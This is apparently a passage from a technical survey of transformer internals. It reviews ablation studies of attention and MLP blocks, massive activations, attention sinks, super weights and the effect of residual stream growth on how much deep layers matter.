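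Larger models can lose a larger share of their attention blocks before their scores fall much. Llama-3-70B, which has 80 attention blocks, averaged 75.1% on the same benchmarks. It averaged 75.2% with 32 blocks removed and 73.3% with 40 removed, so removing half of its attention blocks lowered the average by 1.8 points, compared with 12.2 in the 8B model. The later version of the study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026), also reports a 1.8% drop for Llama-3-70B. It reports redundant attention blocks in randomly initialised models too, which suggests that the redundancy comes from the architecture as well as from training.

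Sok and colleagues compared two ways to remove about one eighth of Gemma-3-4B, deleting either four whole layers or 23 of the 34 attention blocks. Using the same ranking for both, they found that removing the attention blocks did far more damage. It left only 11 attention blocks to move information between tokens, while removing four layers left 30. A model can therefore depend heavily on attention as a whole, even if it has many attention blocks that do little damage when only a few are removed.

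Removing attention blocks can also worsen a model's calibration, which is how well its confidence matches its accuracy, even when accuracy stays the same. Tropeano and colleagues often found this when they removed up to 16 attention blocks from each of their five models. Occasionally accuracy rose. Removing one attention block from Llama-2-7B raised its accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 62.3% to 78.0%, so the block evidently had a large, harmful effect on that task.

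### Stopping all updates beyond a chosen layer

In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) instead removed one kind of block from many layers at once in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model. For each starting layer, they kept the layers below it intact and zeroed either all attention outputs or all MLP outputs from that layer to the end, at every token position. They then checked where the intact model's top next token ranked in the modified model's prediction.

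The table gives some results for the prompt "It would be a good idea to use this technique when". A rank of 1 means the original token was still the top prediction. Layer numbers start at 0.

| First layer affected | Blocks removed | Rank with attention stopped | Rank with MLP stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 346 | 29,138 |
| 1 | 23 | 7 | 29 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 112 |
| 8 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 14 | 9 | 2 |
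| 12 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

When the intervention started in the first few layers, stopping the MLP blocks hurt the original token's rank much more than stopping attention did. Keeping only the first MLP block improved the rank from 29,138 to 29, which suggests that much depends on that block. But from layer 10 to layer 16, stopping attention hurt the rank more.

Nishikawa and colleagues conclude that the final choice of word depends more directly on MLP blocks than on attention blocks. The original token's rank supports this only when blocks are stopped from an early layer onward, but entropy, their other measure, supports it more widely. Entropy is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. Stopping MLP blocks from layer 12 onward changed entropy by 5.03, while stopping attention blocks changed it by only 0.56. The MLP blocks in the upper half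 of the model therefore had a large effect on the distribution, even though the original token stayed near the top without them.

A later start also removes fewer blocks (20 when starting at layer 4, four when starting at layer 20), so we would expect it to do less damage even if every block mattered equally. In a second prompt, however, a later start did more damage. Nishikawa and colleagues stopped attention at every position except the last and measured the entropy of the model's prediction after the word "symbolic". Starting at layer 2 changed the entropy by 0.44, while starting at layer 10 changed it by 2.39, despite removing eight fewer attention blocks. The remaining early attention blocks had apparently produced something that the later layers could not handle correctly without further attention.

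Nishikawa and colleagues tested only one small model and gave detailed results for two prompts. They also used only zeros as replacements, which may inflate the damage.

### A text retriever reverses the ranking

A dense retriever turns each query and document into a single vector and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. Lei and colleagues removed blocks from E5-Mistral, a dense retriever made from Mistral-7B, choosing them with the same cosine score that He and colleagues used. They measured nDCG@10, which is higher when the most relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results, and averaged it over 13 datasets. In a separate experiment, they removed blocks from the ordinary Mistral-7B and then trained what was left as a retriever.

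| Removed | E5-Mistral, no retraining | Mistral-7B, trained after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| 8 attention blocks | 54.3 | 53.8 |
| 16 attention blocks | 2.7 | 53.7 |
| 8 MLP blocks | 57.2 | 55.9 |
| 16 MLP blocks | 24.7 | 55.3 |

Removing attention blocks did more damage than removing MLP blocks in every comparison. E5-Mistral was almost useless without 16 of its 32 attention blocks, but kept some ability without 16 MLP blocks. When Mistral was tested as a text generator, removing MLP blocks did more damage instead. Both models have the same architecture and had blocks removed by the same method, so the architecture alone does not determine which kind of block matters more.

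Lei and colleagues suggest that retrieval relies more on attention than text generation does because the model has to combine information from the whole text into one vector. In text generation, the nearby words are often enough to predict the next one. A retriever also doesn't need to choose a next word, so removing MLP blocks that help with that choice may hurt its performance less.

The right-hand column gives scores after retraining. Retraining lets the remaining blocks take over missing functions, so these scores show how well a model can learn to do without the removed blocks rather than how much a finished model uses them. With 16 attention blocks removed, the model scored 2.7 without retraining and 53.7 with it. Even with retraining, attention blocks were harder to replace than MLP blocks, and Lei and colleagues found the same trend in Llama, Qwen and ModernBERT models.

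### Mathematics and syntax

Mathematical problems can expose damage that multiple-choice tests miss. Sok and colleagues removed the attention heads that gave the most weight to the first token, at a pruning ratio of 12.5%. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy fell only from 64.9% to 64.3% on the multiple-choice benchmarks, but from 86.1% to 31.7% on the GSM8K maths problems.

The effect of removing attention also depends on which layers lose it. In Falcon-H1, removing attention from the middle third left MMLU at 44.1% but reduced GSM8K accuracy from 40% to zero. Borobia and colleagues infer that attention in the middle layers is critical for mathematical reasoning. But this experiment used only 50 problems, and the model solved just two of them when attention was removed from the early third instead. The results therefore don't establish that the middle third matters more than the early third, although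 both clearly matter more than the late third, where removal left accuracy at 26%.

Part of this sensitivity may arise because a worked solution requires many correct tokens in a row, rather than the single correct choice needed for a multiple-choice question. A small increase in the chance of an error at each step can make most of the answers wrong, even if the removed blocks have no special role in mathematics.

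In the syntax experiment by Chen and colleagues, MLP blocks accounted for 65% of the summed effect, which supports the usual ranking of block types. The results did not follow the usual depth trend, as layers 24 to 32 accounted for 38% of the total but make up only a little over a quarter of the model. With the logit lens, the probability of the correct token stayed near zero until layer 20.

The 65% figure may exaggerate the role of MLP blocks, because Chen and colleagues zeroed each MLP block as a whole but zeroed attention one head at a time. Adding up the effects of single heads underestimates the contribution of heads that can stand in for one another, like the eleven GPT-2 heads described earlier. Zeroing each attention block as a whole would give a fairer comparison.

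The table lists the main comparisons. Accuracy and nDCG@10 are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Intervention | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Remove 8 attention blocks | Average accuracy, 8 benchmarks | 70.3 → 69.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Remove 8 MLP blocks | Average accuracy, 8 benchmarks | 70.3 → 53.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | Remove 8 attention blocks | Average accuracy, 8 benchmarks | 68.2 → 68.1 |
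| Llama-2-13B | Remove 8 MLP blocks | Average accuracy, 8 benchmarks | 68.2 → 61.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | Remove 16 of 32 attention blocks | Average accuracy, 4 benchmarks | 67.6 → 55.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | Remove 40 of 80 attention blocks | Average accuracy, 4 benchmarks | 75.1 → 73.3 |
| Pythia-410M | Stop attention from layer 4 | Rank of original top token, one prompt | 1 → 8 |
| Pythia-410M | Stop MLP blocks from layer 4 | Rank of original top token, one prompt | 1 → 112 |
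| E5-Mistral | Remove 16 attention blocks | nDCG@10, 13 retrieval datasets | 59.1 → 2.7 |
| E5-Mistral | Remove 16 MLP blocks | nDCG@10, 13 retrieval datasets | 59.1 → 24.7 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Remove attention from early third | MMLU accuracy | 56.8 → 27.8 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Remove attention from late third | MMLU accuracy | 56.8 → 55.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Remove attention heads, 12.5% ratio | GSM8K accuracy | 86.1 → 31.7 |
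| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | Zero each head and each MLP block separately | Summed fall in probability of correct token, syntax task | 65% from MLP blocks, 35% from attention |

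## Why are the first few MLP blocks so hard to remove?

In the experiment by Nishikawa and colleagues, keeping only the first MLP block of Pythia-410M undid most of the damage caused by removing all the MLP blocks. Two mechanisms could explain why a model depends so heavily on its earliest MLP blocks. The first MLP block can turn each token's embedding into a new vector that later layers use instead of the original. An early MLP block can also write an enormous value at the first token of the text, which attention heads in later layers then use as a default target. Both mechanisms can operate in the same model, and an ordinary ablation disrupts both at once.

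### A replacement for the token embedding

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied the task mentioned earlier, in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. If John gives something away, the right answer is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. On average, the intact model's logit for the right name is 3.56 higher than for the wrong one.

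In one experiment, researchers replaced each MLP block's output with its average over sentences that had the same wording but three unrelated names. The average still indicates that a name belongs at a certain position, but not which name. Replacing the first MLP block's output made the logit difference negative, meaning the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. None of the other 11 MLP blocks had much effect when replaced alone. Replacing all 11 together gave a logit difference of −1.1, about the same as replacing only the first.

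The names' original embeddings were still in the residual stream, but later layers evidently couldn't use them properly in that form.

In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) ran the opposite test on 3,000 web documents. They gave GPT-2 Small's first MLP block the embeddings as usual, then subtracted the original embeddings from the residual stream just after the block added its output.

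| Change to GPT-2 Small | What later layers still receive | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the first MLP block's output | The original embedding and the first attention output | Logit difference on the name task: 3.56 → below 0 |
| Subtract the original embedding after the first MLP block | The outputs of the first attention and MLP blocks | Loss on web text: 3.047 → 3.044 |

Subtracting the embedding barely changed the loss. If the first MLP block only added detail to the embedding, later layers would still need the embedding, and subtracting it would have raised the loss. The first layer's output therefore seems to contain nearly everything that later layers need to know about the token. For this reason, McDougall and colleagues treat the first MLP block's output, computed with attention switched off so that it depends on only one token, as the model's "effective embedding".

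Heads much later in the model can read this effective embedding directly. McDougall and colleagues examined a head in layer 10 (counting from 0) that attends to an earlier word when the model is about to repeat it, and then lowers that word's logit. From the head's weights, they computed how strongly each possible prediction would attend to the effective embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of predictions, the matching token scored highest, so the head can recognise a token from a vector that the first MLP block wrote ten layers earlier.

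The new vector may also contain properties of the word that are hard to use in the original embedding. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) found in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* that GPT-2 computes whether individual words are singular or plural before it computes whether a verb should be singular or plural. In GPT-2 Small, the second step takes place in the attention block of layer 6. This fits with early layers finishing the processing of individual words, but it doesn't show that the first MLP block in particular does this.

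### Would a model with separate matrices do the same?

Replacing the embedding is especially useful in GPT-2 because the model uses the same matrix for its embeddings and its unembedding. The vector that represents "Tower" in the input is also the direction that raises the logit of "Tower" in the output. If that vector passed through the model unchanged, the model would tend to predict "Tower" after "Tower".

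Sharing the matrix also makes the direct path from embedding to logits symmetric. Without any blocks (and ignoring normalisation), the logit of "York" after "New" equals the logit of "New" after "York", because both are the dot product of the two words' vectors. But "New York" is far more common than "York New". McDougall and colleagues cite a proof by Elhage and colleagues that a model with shared matrices and no layers can't fully capture which words follow which. An MLP block can break this symmetry by changing each word's vector before later layers use it.

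A model with separate matrices doesn't have either problem, so there may be less need for its first MLP block to replace the embedding. But Pythia models use separate matrices, and Pythia-410M still depended heavily on its first MLP block. This suggests the dependence isn't confined to models like GPT-2, though the result came from zero ablation on a single prompt. It also doesn't show whether Pythia's later layers can work without the original embedding, as GPT-2's can.

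### From an MLP output to an attention sink

A few values in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a value whose size is above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median or more. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622, compared with a median of 0.2. The model's massive activations occurred in the same two coordinates on every input, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, they occurred only at the first token.

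Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how these values arise and how they affect attention, mainly in Llama and Qwen models:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so an attention block applies the same linear transformation to it in every text. Early attention blocks use this to turn its vector towards a particular direction.
2. An early MLP block responds very strongly to that direction and writes huge values into a few coordinates.
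3. These values stay in the residual stream because most later blocks add far smaller amounts to the same coordinates. One or a few blocks near the end cancel them.
4. Before each attention block, normalisation divides the first token's vector by its size. The massive activations determine that size, so all the other entries shrink almost to zero and the first token looks nearly the same in every text.
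5. Many attention heads give this constant vector a high score. The first token becomes an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention whatever its meaning.

Whether a token produces massive activations depends much more on its position than on which token it is. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced them when placed first, but rarely did elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them because early heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves, much like the first token, which can attend only to itself.

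The response in step 2 is so selective because the MLP blocks in these models multiply two projections of their input. For the tokens concerned, the output in the affected coordinates grows with the square of the input's alignment with the trigger direction. For example, if a coordinate's output is 20 times the square of the alignment, a token with an alignment of 10 receives 2,000, while a token with an alignment of 0.1 receives 0.2.

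A small example also shows the effect of normalisation in step 4. Suppose the first token's vector is (2000, −1500, 1, −2) in one text and (2000, −1500, −3, 4) in another. Normalisation divides each vector by its root-mean-square size, which is about 1,250, so both become approximately (1.6, −1.2, 0, 0).

A sink is useful because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. The vectors that heads copy from the first token are close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the stream. Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 5 and each of ten other tokens a score of 0. Softmax gives the first token 94% of the weight and the others 6% between them. If the first token's score falls to 0 because its massive activations are missing, the other ten tokens receive 91%. The head now copies about 14 times as much from those ten tokens,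 and the same happens in many heads and layers.

### What happens without massive activations?

Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. They measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five benchmarks, on which guessing would score about 40%:

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity | Accuracy |
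|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their averages | 4.88 | 71.92% |

In LLaMA2-7B, this meant changing at most four values per text. Setting the same number of ordinary values to zero did no damage. The massive activations therefore work like the constant in the earlier example of a block that writes 10 plus or minus 1. They carry almost no information about the input, but later layers can't function properly without them.

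In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in Pythia-160M. Setting the six largest activations to zero lowered its accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, while zeroing six random ones lowered it only to 40.6%. They propose that massive activations also make a network's predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input. Some of the damage may therefore come from effects other than the loss of attention sinks.

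These experiments changed the values after an MLP block had written them. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested the block itself in LLaMA3 8B, where the massive activation appears in the first layer. They set the first MLP block's output to zero at the first token only and left its output at every other token alone. The table compares the intact model's middle layers with the ablated model:

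| Measure | Intact | First MLP output zeroed at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heads using the first token as a sink | 85–100% | 0% |
| Entropy of the token vectors | 0.02 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Length of the first token's vector | at least 100 times that of other tokens | within twice that of other tokens |

A head counted as using the sink if it gave the first token an average attention weight of at least 0.3. By this measure, removing one block's output at one token eliminated the sinks throughout the model.

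The entropy in the table measures how evenly the token vectors spread over different directions, and is separate from the entropy of the model's predictions. A value near zero means that almost all of the vectors' combined squared length lies in one direction, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues call compression. They prove that a single sufficiently long vector always causes it. For example, if the first token's vector has length 1,000 and 1,000 other vectors each have length 1, the first accounts for 99.9% of the total squared length. The low entropy therefore doesn't mean that the vectors of ordinary tokens have lost information.

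All three measures describe the model's internal state, so this test doesn't show how much the ablation hurt LLaMA3 8B's predictions. The evidence for severe damage to predictions comes from the zeroing experiments in LLaMA2. In some other models, such as Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in several stages, and removing one stage only partly reduces the compression.

A model can learn to create sinks without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that adding a second normalisation step after each block lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 520. The share of sinks hardly changed (46.0% and 44.7%), and perplexity improved slightly. But a finished model that has learned to use massive activations can't switch to another method when a researcher removes them.

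### A single critical weight

Most of the damage from removing an early MLP block can come from a tiny part of it. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that setting a single weight to zero could raise a model's perplexity about 1,000-fold and reduce its benchmark accuracy to the level of guessing. They call such a weight a super weight.

If a neuron in an MLP block has an activation of 500 and its weight for one coordinate of the output is 4, that weight alone adds 2,000 to that coordinate. Setting that weight to zero removes the massive activation, even though the block's millions of other weights are intact. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found unusually large weights of this kind in the MLP blocks that create massive activations.

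In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the test using the weights that Yu and colleagues had identified. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude in all five models. In OLMo-1B it rose 3,663-fold, and accuracy on four-option science questions fell from 60.7% to 27.0%. In OLMo-7B perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024, but accuracy on the same questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model that can no longer predict ordinary text may still rank four answers fairly well, so a multiple-choice test can understate this kind of damage.

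In five other models, Subramanian and colleagues removed weights chosen by size alone, with no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, because a large weight matters little if its neuron is rarely active. Finding a super weight requires running the model and tracing the largest activations back to their source. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activations on all 1,000 text samples. They were spread over layers 1 to 12 of 16, so weights linked to large activations aren't confined to the earliest blocks.

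*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports a similar concentration in models whose MLP blocks contain many alternative sub-networks, called experts. A very small number of these experts are pivotal to the model's computation.

 

### Telling the two mechanisms apart

Zeroing an early MLP block at every position removes both the replacement embeddings and any massive activation that the block writes. A large rise in loss therefore doesn't show which of the two the model needed. Choosing the positions or the replacement value more carefully can separate them:

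| Change to the MLP block's output | Replacement embeddings | Massive activation at the first token |
|---|---|---|
| Zero at every position | removed | removed |
| Zero at the first token only | kept at all other tokens | removed |
| Zero everywhere except the first token | removed at all other tokens | kept |
| Separate average for each position | mostly removed | mostly kept |

If zeroing the block's output at the first token alone causes most of the damage, the model mainly depends on the massive activation. It mainly depends on the block's output at ordinary tokens if zeroing every token except the first does about as much damage as zeroing them all. In models such as LLaMA2-7B, researchers would also have to treat full stops and line breaks separately, since these can have massive activations too.

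An average that replaces a block's output must be specific to each position. If a block writes 2,000 to one coordinate at the first token of a 1,000-token text and almost nothing to that coordinate elsewhere, the average over all positions is about 2. Using that average would remove the massive activation as effectively as zeroing the block.

The name experiment in GPT-2 Small comes close to isolating the replacement embedding. Wang and colleagues replaced the first MLP block's output with its average over sentences built from the same template, which all start with the same word. The block's output at that word is the same in every sentence, as with Li and Janson's padding token, so averaging doesn't change it. The ablation therefore left any massive activation at the first token in place, and the reversal of the logit difference must have come from other positions.

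The two mechanisms can also belong to different blocks. The massive activation appears in the second layer of LLaMA2-7B, in the seventh layer of Qwen3 8B, and even later in some models. Even then, ablating the first MLP block could disrupt both mechanisms, because it changes the vector that triggers a later MLP block to write the massive activation.

The earliest MLP blocks were also critical in an experiment on a very different task. In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on billions of payment records, written out as text, to predict a yes-or-no label. They trained a simple classifier to recover the label from the residual stream after each of the 16 layers. Its accuracy normally rose steadily with depth. When they replaced the output of either of the first two MLP blocks with an average, accuracy stopped rising within two or three layers, well below its usual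 final level. Replacing any other MLP block, or any one of the 512 attention heads, had little effect.

The comparison with attention is uneven because it compares single heads with whole MLP blocks, as in the syntax experiment by Chen and colleagues. Dou and colleagues suggest that early blocks matter more because the residual stream grows with depth, so later contributions are relatively small. That could explain a gradual decline, but it doesn't readily explain why the effect was large for the first two MLP blocks and small for the third. Either of the two mechanisms could produce that sharp drop. Llama 3.2 1B, like GPT-2, uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the result doesn't show whether models with separate matrices depend on their first MLP blocks for the same reason.

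## Why do many later blocks have smaller effects?

The simplest explanation for the small effects of many late blocks is that the residual stream's norm grows with depth as blocks add to it, so an output of a given norm changes the stream's direction less in a late layer than in an early one. This explanation is probably incomplete. Late blocks may also have a different role from early ones, adjusting the prediction for the current token without producing much that later tokens need.

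### A longer stream is harder to turn

Because of normalisation, each block and the unembedding respond to the stream's direction, not its length. If a block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, it turns a stream of length 10 by 5.7 degrees but a stream of length 100 by only 0.57 degrees.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) points out that the stream tends to grow even if each new output is at right angles to it. Suppose each block adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. After four blocks the stream has length 2, and the next output turns it by 26.6 degrees. After 100 blocks it has length 10, and the next output turns it by only 5.7 degrees. The stream grows faster if the outputs point in similar directions.

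At the start of training, all blocks produce outputs of about the same length because normalisation gives them inputs of the same size. Csordás and colleagues note that training could offset the growth of the residual stream by giving later layers larger weights, but most models are trained with weight decay, which penalises large weights. Training still offsets some of the growth. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) found that in 16 language models from nine families, the learned scaling constants in the normalisation steps increase with depth, most clearly in the step before the MLP block.

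We would expect growth of the residual stream to mainly weaken later blocks' indirect effects, which act through other blocks, and to leave their direct effects largely intact. The final normalisation divides every block's output by the same number, so growth doesn't make a late block's direct effect smaller than that of an early block with an output of the same length. But the early block adds its output when the stream is shorter, so it changes the stream's direction more, which changes the input to every later block.

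### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trace the weakness of deep layers to Pre-LN, the now standard layout that normalises each block's input but not the stream itself. If $f$ is an attention or MLP block, the derivative of the stream after the block with respect to the stream before it is

$$I + \frac{\partial f(\text{LN}(x))}{\partial\, \text{LN}(x)} \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{LN}(x)}{\partial x}$$

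Here LN is the normalisation step and $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Normalisation divides by the stream's standard deviation $\sigma$, so the last factor shrinks as $\sigma$ grows. In deep layers, the whole expression approaches $I$, so a small change in the stream passes through almost unchanged.

Over all the layers, the sensitivity of the final stream to the first layer's input is at most

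$$\prod_{\ell} \left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_\ell} + \frac{B}{\sigma_\ell^2}\right)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. Suppose $A = 1$, $B = 0$, and $\sigma$ starts at 1 and doubles at every layer. The first five factors are 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and 1.0625, with a product of 4.48. Infinitely many further layers would raise the bound only to 4.77.

The argument has two weak points. First, Sun and colleagues prove only that the variance $\sigma^2$ grows at a rate between linear and exponential, and the bound levels off like this only near the exponential end. Second, a block whose derivative is close to $I$ may still add a lot. Its output responds little to a change of fixed size because such a change turns a long vector less, but that output may still be long and differ greatly between inputs that point in different directions.

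Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained two models of 130 million parameters that differed only in where normalisation took place. In the Pre-LN model, removing most layers after the first did little damage. The other model used Post-LN, the older layout that normalises the stream itself after each addition. Its deep layers were critical, while its early ones were easy to remove. BERT-Large, a published Post-LN model, also depended more on its deep layers.

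We would expect this reversal if the stream's length matters. In a Post-LN model, every normalisation shrinks what earlier blocks added to the stream. If each new output is as long as the stream and at right angles to it, each normalisation divides the older contributions by $\sqrt{2}$, so they shrink 32-fold over ten blocks.

### Does controlling the growth help?

The fix that Sun and colleagues propose, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of each block in layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. The factor is 1/2 in layer 4 and 1/5 in layer 25. In a 130-million-parameter model, it lowered the variance of the last layer's output from about 175 to 25. It also lowered perplexity at every size in their main comparison:

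| Model | Training tokens | Pre-LN | With LayerNorm Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-130M | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| LLaMA-250M | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| LLaMA-350M | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| LLaMA-1B | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In a separate test of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50. When Sun and colleagues removed single layers from the 130-million-parameter model, the damage varied less with depth than before, and removing deep layers did more damage.

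The reason the fix works is less clear. With the weights held constant, a smaller input generally gives a smaller output, which would make a late block weaker. The benefit must therefore come from how the weights develop during training. In variants tested on the 130-million-parameter model, scaling only the MLP outputs lowered perplexity slightly, to 26.43, while scaling only the attention outputs raised it to 26.89. These differences are too small to show which kind of block causes the problem.

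*SiameseNorm* (2026), another design that limits growth, gave a similar result. It normalises the main stream periodically to keep its size stable, and removing single layers from the trained model raised the loss more than in a Pre-LN model. But Srivastava and Kanan got good results with a method that increases growth. Their method, LayerRoPE, scales down each block's input and scales up its output, which made the variance of the stream 4 to 100 times as large in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

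They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, which Sun and colleagues had not done. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 48.0% with Pre-LN, 50.9% with LayerNorm Scaling and 52.6% with LayerRoPE. In a test of very deep, narrow models, the loss rose beyond 96 layers with LayerNorm Scaling but kept falling almost steadily up to 512 layers with LayerRoPE. Extra layers can therefore still help when the stream is long. Both methods give deep blocks a smaller input, and the size of that input may matter more than the length of the stream.

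Lower loss also doesn't prove that late layers have started to build on one another. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, trained ten designs with about 400 million parameters each and tested this in two ways. They skipped one layer and measured how much a later layer's output changed, and they swapped two layers and measured the change in loss. The table gives the share of layer pairs with a strong effect in 32-layer models, leaving out the first quarter of the layers:

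| Design | Skipping one layer strongly changes the other | Swapping the two strongly changes the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | about 1% | about 8% |
| Hyper-Connections | about 7% | about 35% |
| Full Attention Residuals | about 16% | about 46% |

Hyper-Connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones and learn how to mix them. Attention Residuals give each block a learned weighted average of all earlier outputs instead of a plain sum. Designs that changed only the normalisation, including LayerNorm Scaling, had few strong interactions between late layers, much like Pre-LN. Adding outputs with equal weight may therefore be part of the cause, regardless of the sum's norm.

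Even with strong interactions, most later layers in the Hyper-Connections model had little effect on accuracy on science questions when removed. Removing the first layer did by far the most damage. Both results also held in the Pre-LN model.

### The current token and future tokens

The study by Csordás and colleagues shows most clearly that the answer depends on what researchers measure. In Llama 3.1 70B, the length of each block's output relative to the stream it joins drops around the middle of the network. The study also measured the output's direction, using its cosine similarity with the stream. A value near zero means that the output is nearly at right angles to the stream, as it would be if the block wrote something new. A negative value suggests that the block erases something already in the stream, and a positive value suggests that the block strengthens something already there.

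The cosine was near zero in the first layer and mostly positive in the next few. It was mostly negative for the rest of the first half, then turned sharply positive near the middle, at about the depth where the relative length dropped. The drop was especially large for attention blocks. But cosine similarity can hide new information. If a block adds (2, 1) to a stream of (10, 0), the cosine is 0.89, so the block seems to be strengthening the stream, even though the second entry is new.

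Csordás and colleagues then skipped whole layers. To measure the effect of a skipped layer on a later layer $l$, they compared what layer $l$ added to the stream in the two runs:

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l) \rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1} - h_l \rVert}$$

The bars mark values from the run with the skipped layer. If layer $l$ normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) in that run, the change has length 3, the original has length 5, and the score is 3/5 = 0.6.

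To isolate the effect on future tokens, they chose a position in the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured changes only after it. The results for layers in the second half, compared with those in the first, were:

| What they measured | Effect of skipping a layer in the second half |
|---|---|
| Outputs of later layers, all tokens | weaker |
| Predictions, all tokens | about as strong |
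| Outputs of later layers, future tokens | almost none, except for a few layers near the top |
| Predictions, future tokens | much weaker |

The second half of the network matters about as much as the first half for the prediction at the current token, but it has little effect on future tokens. Csordás and colleagues infer that the late layers make largely independent adjustments to the current prediction. The logit lens supports this, since its predictions start to approach the model's final prediction around the middle of the network.

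Some decline in the effect on future tokens is unavoidable, because higher layers have fewer attention blocks above them to carry their results to later tokens, and the top layer has none. But this doesn't fully explain the decline, because the effect was already small near the middle, with about half the layers remaining. The number of remaining layers doesn't fully explain the weaker effect on later layers either, because the score measures the change in each later layer separately.

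These results come from ten grade-school maths problems, and each value is the largest change over all tokens and problems. Since even the largest effects on future tokens were small, the maximum is strong evidence that late layers barely affect them. It is weaker evidence that late layers matter for the current token, because a layer could have a large effect on one token and almost none on the rest. The pattern was less pronounced in Qwen 3 models.

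In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) repeated the measurements on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They again found that layers in the second half had less influence, but the depth of the transition from computation to refinement depended on the measure. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, on the same kind of maths problems, the average cosine turned positive at layer 46. The KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction fell below half its maximum only at layer 57, and the overlap between their top five tokens passed 30% at layer 59.

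If late layers carried out the later steps of a calculation, they should matter more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no such shift with harder maths problems or with questions that required more reasoning steps. Hu and colleagues found similar transition depths for everyday text, grade-school maths and competition maths, although they describe their logit-lens measures as somewhat unstable.

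### Four stages of inference

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that a language model goes through four stages between its first layer and its last:

| Stage | Proposed function | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention concentrates on nearby tokens, and removing the first layer is disastrous |
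| Feature engineering | Work out what words mean in context | Probes for word meaning become more accurate, but the logit lens is still uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn these features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Remove unlikely candidates | Neurons that suppress particular tokens become common, and MLP outputs get longer |

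Lad and colleagues tested how much each layer matters in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models by removing single layers and, separately, swapping neighbouring ones. They ran the altered models on a million tokens of varied text. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original next-token accuracy, but the damage was concentrated at the start and end of the network. Changing the first layer was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was about as bad in some models, though not in GPT-2. In the middle, swapping two neighbouring layers did less damage than removing one, so what neighbouring layers do must not depend much on their order.

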